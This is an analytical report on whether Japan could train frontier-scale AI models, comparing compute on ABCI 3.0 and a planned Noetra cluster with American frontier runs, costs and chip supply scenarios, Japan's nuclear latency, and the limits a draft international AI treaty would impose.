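The last row shows that at 8-bit precision, Noetra's cluster would be as fast as the 100,000 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, but at 16-bit precision it would be less than half as fast. The benchmark of 10²⁷ FLOP for a frontier run in late 2026 assumes that OpenAI trained at 16 bits, and it doubles if OpenAI used 8 bits. Noetra's cluster could therefore complete between a third and three-quarters of such a run in 90 days.

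Forty percent utilisation may be too generous for newer chips. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters, from scratch. Lockwood reports that the main run used 8,192 Blackwell chips and lost 51 hours, or 10 percent of its time, to overhead, which implies it lasted about three weeks. Training on about 33.5 trillion tokens takes 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, so the chips averaged about 19 percent of their 16-bit peak. According to zrss in *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, Microsoft measured a similar 18 to 22 percent on an early version of the system. A Japanese team training a similar model might get only half the FLOP in the table.

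### The frontier in mid-2028

Noetra's cluster is due to start in June 2028. By then, frontier training runs will reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP if they grow 2.5-fold a year from 10²⁷, or 1.1 × 10²⁸ if they grow at the historical fivefold rate. A 90-day run on Noetra's cluster would use between a thirtieth and a fifth of the compute of a frontier run at the same precision, whether 16-bit or 8-bit.

The largest American sites will be much further ahead in total computing power. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month in 16-bit arithmetic by the end of 2027, whereas Noetra's cluster could do about five a month.

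These assumptions have the largest effect on how Noetra's cluster compares with the frontier:

| Assumption | Less favourable | More favourable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier level in late 2026 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10 times |
| Length of Noetra's run | 90 days | Nine months | 3 times |
| Frontier growth until mid-2028 | 5-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 2.8 times |
| Precision, if both sides use the same | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2.2 times |
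| Utilisation | 20% | 40% | 2 times |

A nine-month training run would help more than anything else Noetra can control. But it would finish in 2029, when the frontier would be even higher, and it would leave little time on the machine for other work.

FugakuNEXT, the supercomputer planned for around 2030, won't close the gap. Its 16-bit target implies about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Notebookcheck's *FugakuNEXT* gives the machine's 8-bit target as 600 exaflops, but that is four times the 16-bit target, so it probably includes the doubling for matrices that are half zeros.

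### Four ways to get there

The table assumes that the government decides in January 2027 to train the largest model it can. The training FLOP ranges cover different precisions and utilisation rates, but the pooling estimate uses only 16-bit arithmetic. The dates are rough estimates.

| Case | Training FLOP | Finished model | Cost | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool today's machines | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | August to December 2027 | $25–270 million for the run | Preparing the team and its experiments |
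| Wait for Noetra's cluster | 2 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ | Late 2028 to mid-2029 | $4–5 billion for the site | Construction and delivery of chips |
| Crash programme of imports | 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ | 2030 to 2031 | $65 billion | Power and construction |
| No foreign supply | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ with existing chips, 10²⁷ with Japanese ones | 2027 with existing chips, 2032 to 2035 or later with Japanese ones | $40–60 billion for the Japanese chips and site | Making complete accelerators |

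### Pooling today's machines

Japan's public and subsidised machines are equivalent to a little over 30,000 H100s. SoftBank Corp. has since started another cluster, with 1,224 Blackwell chips at first and more than 4,000 planned, according to SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025). The completed cluster would equal about 10,700 H100s and could perform 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than ABCI 3.0 could.

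Together, these machines could in theory perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but they are in different cities, use several generations of chips and already have users. Developers can train across distant sites by letting each site work alone for a while and then merging the results, but nobody in Japan has shown that this works for such a large model. Using a single machine is safer, but it limits the run to 2–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

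The operators of ABCI 3.0 have not yet run a job on the whole machine. AIST's benchmark run for the TOP500 ranking used 416 of the 766 servers for 33 minutes. A training run would need nearly all 766 for three months.

A team might need three to six months to collect data, run small experiments and fix its software, while AIST cleared the machine of other users. Training would take another three months, and later stages, such as reinforcement learning, one or two more. The training run would cost about $23 million on ABCI 3.0, or $130–270 million on all the machines at ordinary rental prices. The experiments could cost several times as much as the run and would need the same scarce chips.

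A run of this size would no longer be exceptional. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 by the start of 2027.

A good team could get far more out of Japan's existing machines than Japan has so far. The main training run for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 used about three times as much computation as the largest published Japanese run, and ABCI 3.0 could repeat it in one to two months. Microsoft trained the model without copying the outputs of other companies' models, and it scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests the ability to fix problems in real software. The computation figure excludes Microsoft's experiments and the reinforcement learning that followed the main run, so ABCI alone would not be enough to reproduce the whole project. Still, the comparison suggests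 that Japan's immediate problem is as much a lack of experience as a lack of chips.

### Waiting for Noetra's cluster

Construction at Noetra's site should take 14 months. Engineers would then need perhaps one to six months to test the cluster before starting a 90-day training run. After the later training stages, the model would be ready between late 2028 and mid-2029.

The racks may cost more than the $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated. Young Liu, chairman of the Taiwanese server maker Foxconn, priced each rack of 72 Rubin chips at $9.1 million, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. In October 2026 the research firm Bernstein cut its estimate from $9.1 million to $7.52 million because it revised its assumptions about memory prices and storage, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). At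 those prices, Noetra's 382 racks would cost $2.9 billion to $3.5 billion, compared with the $2.4 billion the state has budgeted for the project's first year.

Adding the building, cooling and power equipment brings the total to $4.2–5 billion. That would use most of the state's maximum funding of $6.1 billion, which also has to pay for engineers and research. Noetra could save some money by moving into an existing building, such as SoftBank's at Sakai, and might get a lower price from Nvidia.

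NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips in its most power-efficient arrangement, so Noetra's planned 140 megawatts could support up to 56,000, about twice its first order. Doubling the cluster would mostly require more money and chips, and could be the fastest large expansion available to Japan after 2028.

Noetra must also use the machine for experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about half of them for research and training. Noetra's cluster will equal 110,000 H100s at 16 bits or 240,000 at 8 bits. If one final run takes 90 days, three-quarters of the year will be left for experiments, which is close to MiniMax's split. OpenAI devoted an even larger share to experiments. A nine-month run on Noetra's cluster would therefore be a gamble that the team had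 already made the right design choices elsewhere.

### A crash programme with American consent

SoftBank's $64.6 billion investment in OpenAI is a useful measure of what a very large programme could buy. Liu put the full cost of a Rubin data centre at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, while Bernstein estimated $39.5 billion in October. Epoch AI had earlier estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power for a typical site, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

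At $47 billion per gigawatt, $64.6 billion buys 1.4 gigawatts. At $39.5 billion, it buys 1.6. Using Foxconn's figure of 3,557 racks per gigawatt, such a site would hold 350,000 to 420,000 Rubin chips. In 90 days at 40 percent utilisation they could perform:

- 4.4 to 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16 bits
- 1.9 to 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 8 bits

This is about as much 16-bit computing power as Colossus 2 has today. The prices are for typical, mostly American sites, and construction in Japan is expensive. But if everything except the computers cost 30 percent more, the total would rise by only about 10 percent.

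Even with ample funding, the site would take years to build. Epoch AI puts the time to build a gigawatt of capacity in the United States at 2.1 years, measured from the first visible land clearing or building work. That excludes much of the time spent finding a site and securing a grid connection. In Japan, these steps could take six to twelve months for a site that already has a large connection, and much longer around Inzai. With a good site and emergency priority, the full 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts might be ready between late 2029 and the end of 2030. Commissioning and training would add about half a year.

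A smaller first stage would be faster. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision would need about 80,000 Rubin chips, 310 megawatts and $12–15 billion. Japan might finish such a run in 2029. Building four or five sites of this size instead of one large site would make it easier to find enough power, but no single site could then train the largest model.

The chips could also arrive late. Nvidia expected Rubin to be in short supply throughout its production run, according to a May 2026 headline listed with 董's report, *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*. American permission to export would not put Japan ahead of OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta in the queue. Japan might need the American government to ask Nvidia to give it priority.

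If the full site opened at the end of 2029 and frontier growth had slowed to 2.5-fold a year, a 90-day run there would be about a third the size of a frontier run. At fivefold growth, it would be less than a twentieth the size. Even spending $65 billion would therefore bring Japan near the frontier only if the leading developers slowed down or stopped.

That possibility affects what Japan should buy in advance. Foxconn's figures imply that the equipment in a Rubin data centre loses $7.8 billion in value per gigawatt each year, or $11–13 billion for the whole programme, so keeping unused chips in reserve would be very expensive. The buildings, substations and cooling systems last much longer and cost about $15 billion per gigawatt. A 400-megawatt site without computers would cost around $6 billion, and Japan could keep it for years. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days from the completion of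 a building's roof to its first operation, including time to install racks. With the power already connected, Japan could probably have a working cluster within six months of receiving the chips.

With American consent, Japan could rent computing in the United States instead of building at home. SoftBank Corp. and SoftBank Group are setting up a company called SB Neo to rent out AI computing there from fiscal 2027, according to SoftBank Group. It is aimed at American businesses, but a Japanese developer could perhaps rent from it or from a larger cloud company. Renting enough chips for a 10²⁷ run would cost $1.2–2.4 billion and avoid years of construction, provided a supplier had that many available. Japanese engineers would gain the experience they lack, but the machines would remain under American control.

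### Without foreign supply

If imports stopped tomorrow, Japan could pool its existing machines and train a model using around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could repeat this for several years, with fewer working chips each time. If imports stopped after June 2028, Noetra's cluster would raise the limit more than tenfold. The date imports stopped would therefore affect the size of model Japan could train more than anything it could manufacture in the following few years.

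Replacing the imports would take much longer. Even if ASML and IBM continued to support Rapidus and only accelerators were unavailable, Japan would depend on Rapidus delivering its high-performance process between 2029 and the early 2030s. It would also need a training chip designed for that process. Much of the design work could be done while Rapidus improved its yields, but the finished chip could not be tested until the factory was ready.

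High-bandwidth memory would probably take as long as the processor. Even with wafers from Micron's Hiroshima plant, Japan would need a large factory to assemble them into stacks. Building one and learning to run it might take two to four years. Rapidus would also have to scale up its packaging, which it plans to start doing in 2028.

Rapidus's first output could still be useful. If yields on large chips are poor, Rapidus might make only 700 accelerators a month and need 14 months to make 10,000. If each matched a Blackwell, together they could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than any single machine in Japan can today. A 10²⁷ FLOP run in the same time would need more than ten times as many accelerators. If assembling the cluster and debugging its software took another year, Japan might complete such a run between 2032 and 2035.

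This effort would cost perhaps $40–60 billion. Rapidus's 2-nanometre generation accounts for about $26 billion of that, much of which the state has already approved. A memory programme as large as Micron's newest one in Hiroshima would add $9 billion, and the rest would cover chip design, packaging, a data centre and inevitable failures.

If ASML and the American equipment makers also withdrew, Japan would have to make chips with an older kind of process. A training run as large as the frontier runs of late 2026 might then not happen until the late 2030s, if at all.

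### What released models and AI assistants would save

Starting from a released model would help most if Japan pooled today's machines. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, like the trillion-parameter example in the first section, training on another trillion tokens takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The whole of ABCI 3.0 could do that in less than a day. The team would spend most of its time on data, testing and reinforcement learning, and might have a useful model in two to four months instead of seven to eleven.

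The saving almost disappears for larger runs. Training that example from scratch took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1 percent of what Noetra's cluster could do in 90 days. A larger model usually needs a new design and much more training, so Noetra would still have to do nearly all the work itself. The team could still use a released model to generate training data, test its reinforcement learning methods and serve customers while the site was under construction.

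Frontier models can also help with research by writing training software, searching logs for the cause of a failure and planning small experiments. Sakana AI intends to use them this way for its Sawara models. Good AI assistants might halve the months of preparation for the pooled machines and Noetra's cluster. In a crash programme they would save little time overall, because the team could prepare during construction.

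AI assistants might help most with Japanese-made accelerators, which would need much new software. They could work on hundreds of compiler failures like those at Preferred Networks at the same time, and perhaps cut a year from the schedule. But a country cut off from foreign chips might also lose access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude. It could still use any open-weight model it had already downloaded, though running each copy would take up some of its remaining chips.

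Released models and AI assistants do not supply electricity, high-bandwidth memory or accelerators. Assistants may even worsen an accelerator shortage, because a team that can plan ten times as many experiments needs more hardware to run them. People still have to replace failed parts and decide whether to stop a run that is going wrong.

### If last year's best model is enough

Japan's position is much better if reaching the frontier means matching the best model of a year earlier. In December 2026 the target would be OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities at the end of 2025.

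OpenAI has not said how much computation that model took. It may have taken far less than the largest training runs of the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the growth of earlier GPT models, but that it broke the trend. A plausible range for GPT-5.2 Pro is 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A follower also benefits from better methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text falls by almost two-thirds a year. If Japanese engineers knew all the improvements of the past year, they could match GPT-5.2 Pro with roughly 4 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range overlaps with what all of Japan's machines could do together. But developers keep many of their methods secret, so a Japanese team would probably need more computation.

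The target would also move during the project. A pooled run would finish in late 2027, so matching the best model from a year earlier would mean matching one from late 2026. Even with a full year of better methods, that would take about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the most that the pooled machines could provide in 90 days.

Noetra would have a real chance of being only about a year behind the frontier at the end of 2028, which would mean matching the best model of late 2027. At the growth rates used above, and allowing for a year of better methods, this would take 0.9 to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Noetra's cluster could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision, or 1.0 × 10²⁷ in nine months at 16-bit precision. The full crash programme would also have enough computing power to stay about a year behind, unless frontier training compute kept growing close to fivefold a year.

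Japan could meet this standard without a large training run by downloading an open-weight model, but only as long as foreign developers keep releasing ones that are less than a year behind the frontier.

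## The comparison with Japan's nuclear capability

Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has the material, plants and skilled people to build a weapon, probably within a year or two. Its position in AI is weaker. Japan owns its plutonium, but it has to import accelerators and has no proven factory of its own for making them. It also cannot know how large a training run would be enough. A strict international limit on training would leave most of Japan's AI computers in place but prevent their use for large training runs.

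### Plutonium without a bomb

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Separated plutonium is plutonium that a reprocessing plant has extracted from used reactor fuel, the hardest step towards making it usable in a weapon. About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan and the rest was in Britain and France, which reprocessed fuel for Japanese utilities.

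The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the plutonium in Japan would be enough for more than 1,200. Most of it is mixed with uranium in powder or fresh reactor fuel, and engineers would have to purify it and turn it into metal before using it in a bomb.

Japan has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons, and it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In June 2026 the agency concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 2025. Japan has a policy of reducing its plutonium stockpile, but it used no plutonium in 2025.

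Japan's ability to separate more plutonium is currently limited. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*, the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is still under construction, and the older one at Tokai is being decommissioned.

### What such a position is worth

A "recessed deterrent" is a nuclear force that a country keeps unassembled in peacetime, or with its warheads stored apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. The Indian strategist Jasjit Singh proposed the term and Ashley Tellis developed it in 2001, according to *Recessed Deterrence in South Asia* (2023). *India's Recessed Deterrence* (2019) applies the term to India, which has warheads. Because Japan has none, scholars usually describe its position as nuclear latency.

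*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, describes three ways latency might deter an enemy. A country can threaten to build a bomb, threaten to build one and use it later in the same conflict, or leave its rivals unsure whether it already has one. Fuhrmann uses Japan as an example of the second, a possible delayed attack. China or North Korea might be more cautious in a crisis because Japan could arm itself before it ended. Fuhrmann cites a 1999 American intelligence estimate that Japan could make a crude bomb within a year. Other estimates range from under six months to two years.

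Many scholars doubt that a latent nuclear capability deters anyone. Kenneth Waltz argued that latent powers would rush to arm in a crisis, and Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor". Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded that latency alone brings few security benefits. The main weakness is delay, because an enemy may win the war or destroy the nuclear plants before the bomb is ready. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants to keep it from getting the bomb.

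Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, thinks nuclear latency can deter under certain conditions. The country must be able to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the stakes must be high enough to make its threat believable, and other governments must trust that it is not already building a bomb. Fuhrmann still considers Japan, Germany and the Netherlands particularly well placed to meet these conditions.

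### Accelerators, factories and people

AI accelerators can be compared to plutonium, chip factories to the plants that make nuclear material, and model developers to weapon designers.

Accelerators resemble plutonium in that they are scarce, expensive and fairly easy for inspectors to count. Japan also obtained much of its plutonium through foreign plants, including about 1.3 tonnes that arrived from France in 2025. But plutonium lasts much longer than accelerators and needs no further help from the supplier. Japan's stock in Britain shrank by only about 0.1 percent in 2025, whereas idle AI capacity soon loses value because accelerators wear out or become outdated within years and training methods keep changing.

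Japan's chip factories are a poor match for its nuclear plants, which are under Japanese control. TSMC owns a majority stake in the Kumamoto plants, and Rapidus has yet to show that its process works. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant is also unfinished. Its construction began in 1993, and the operator has postponed completion more than 20 times. The delay matters little for nuclear latency because Japan already has tonnes of separated plutonium, but the country has no comparable stock of Japanese AI accelerators to fall back on if Rapidus fails.

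The nuclear record also suggests that failure or a long delay at Rapidus would not be unusual. Countries that learned to enrich uranium or separate plutonium took about ten years on average to produce significant quantities, according to the figures Fuhrmann cites. Of the 18 countries that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded. Rapidus, founded in 2022, would match the ten-year average if it produced AI processors in 2032.

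Japan's workforce is in some ways better prepared to build AI than nuclear weapons. Its engineers can train models openly, sell them and publish their mistakes, whereas nobody in Japan is known to be designing nuclear weapons. But AI also requires more skill once a country has the main materials. Fuhrmann considers obtaining the nuclear material by far the hardest step, after which a country can make a crude bomb with relative ease. A country that obtains 100,000 accelerators still has much of the difficult work to do, as the gap in quality between DeepSeek V3 and LLM-jp-3 172B shows.

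A nuclear programme also has a known endpoint, because a design from 1945 could still destroy a city, however advanced other countries' weapons have become. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train an AI model that gave Japan comparable influence. A Japanese model that matched GPT-6 Astra in 2029 might not worry other countries if American models were far better by then. If other countries stopped frontier training, the best existing models would become a fixed target, and Japan would have time to approach it.

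In that situation, Japan could threaten to start its own frontier training if another country broke the agreement. This resembles a threat to build a bomb more than a threat to use one. Japan's threat would have little influence without American support.

### What an agreement would leave in place

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has published a draft treaty with numerical limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

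The draft would require any group of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. It would require approval for training a new model with more than 10²² FLOP and ban training above 10²⁴. For further training of a model that existed before the treaty, the ban would start at 10²³.

The table shows how soon Japan's machines would reach these limits if each ran a single job in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation.

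| Limit in the draft | ABCI 3.0 | Noetra's planned cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Declared facility: over 16 H100-equivalents | 380 times the limit | 6,900 times the limit |
| Approval needed: 10²² FLOP | 67 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Ban on further training: 10²³ FLOP | 11 hours | 38 minutes |
| Ban on new training: 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.7 days | 6.3 hours |

Using 8-bit arithmetic would not get around the limits, because the draft counts every operation regardless of precision. Noetra's cluster would reach the ban's threshold sooner, in about an hour and a half.

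Japan has already trained models that would exceed these limits. LLM-jp-3 172B took more than twice the computation the draft would allow for a new model, and the 100-billion-parameter models from Preferred Networks and Stockmark took slightly more than the draft would allow. A company could still train DeepSeek V3 on another 200 billion tokens of Japanese, but only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on another trillion tokens would be illegal.

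Owners could keep their computers where they are and continue running existing models on them. Inspectors would monitor the machines continuously and could require slower connections between chips, which would allow a cluster to answer users' questions but make large-scale training impractical. Where inspectors could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the machines off. Sales of accelerators between members would normally be approved, so Noetra could probably still receive its order if the treaty came into force before June 2028.

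Noetra might also obtain an exemption for some of its work. The draft encourages research on robots for specific tasks and lets the treaty's technical body authorise larger training runs that it considers safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Noetra would have a good case for a model that controls a welding robot, but a weaker one for its planned general model for text, images, video and audio.

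The draft treaty would restrict Rapidus more than TSMC. Both could make AI chips under monitoring, which would also cover high-bandwidth memory and packaging. But the United States and China would have to agree to every transfer of equipment for making AI chips, so China could block the scanners for Rapidus's second factory. The treaty would also restrict research that improves AI chips or the way factories make them. Rapidus might therefore have to stop before it had finished developing its process, while TSMC could continue with one that already works. The same restriction could apply to Preferred Networks' next training chip.

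A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. This is much stricter than the NPT, which lets a country leave after three months' notice and does not itself require the country to surrender its plutonium. Japan could therefore keep its latent AI capacity only by staying in the agreement, where using that capacity for a large training run would break the rules.

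If Japan did break them, ABCI could pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than a week. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving chips in place makes such a breakout faster. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using existing AI, and to rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement. Enforcement could mean sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

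Other proposals would constrain Japan much less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which set numerical limits. These four ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁷ would not restrict training on ABCI, and Noetra's cluster could exceed it in 90 days only by using 8-bit arithmetic. But the two proposals with the highest training limits also cap computing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. ABCI's 16-bit peak is below both caps, while that of Noetra's cluster is 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, just above the higher one.

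### How officials explain the programmes

Japanese officials mostly describe their AI programmes as industrial policy. In an October 2025 presentation, Tsuruoka, an official in METI's AI strategy office, argued that Japan had missed the internet revolution and had a "digital deficit" as a result, meaning that it spends more on foreign digital services than it earns from selling its own abroad. The deficit was ¥6.7 trillion in 2024, and complete dependence on foreign AI could increase it. NEDO gives the same concern as a reason for Noetra's project, which is also meant to strengthen manufacturing and Japan's ability to develop AI. METI also wants the project to help Japanese companies catch up with the United States and China, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*.

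台灣產經新聞網 reports that robots are also central to Japan's answer to its labour shortage, and that Japan hopes to win more than 30 percent of a world robot market worth ¥60 trillion by 2040.

Security comes up most often in connection with supply, as in the government's reasons for backing Rapidus and Noetra. Asia Times also reports concern in Tokyo that American and Chinese progress in AI could harm Japan's national security.

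These programmes are therefore a hedge against losing access to foreign chips and models, but none of the officials or documents cited here describes a plan to keep the means of starting frontier training after an international agreement had stopped it.

Public statements do not always give all of a government's reasons. In 1969 Japanese foreign ministry officials wrote in an internal policy paper, not made public until the 1990s, that Japan should keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. The paper is direct evidence that some officials saw the civilian nuclear programme as a hedge. For the AI programmes, the evidence cited here shows only that Japan is acquiring some of the means to develop frontier AI, and its industrial and supply concerns are enough to explain why.
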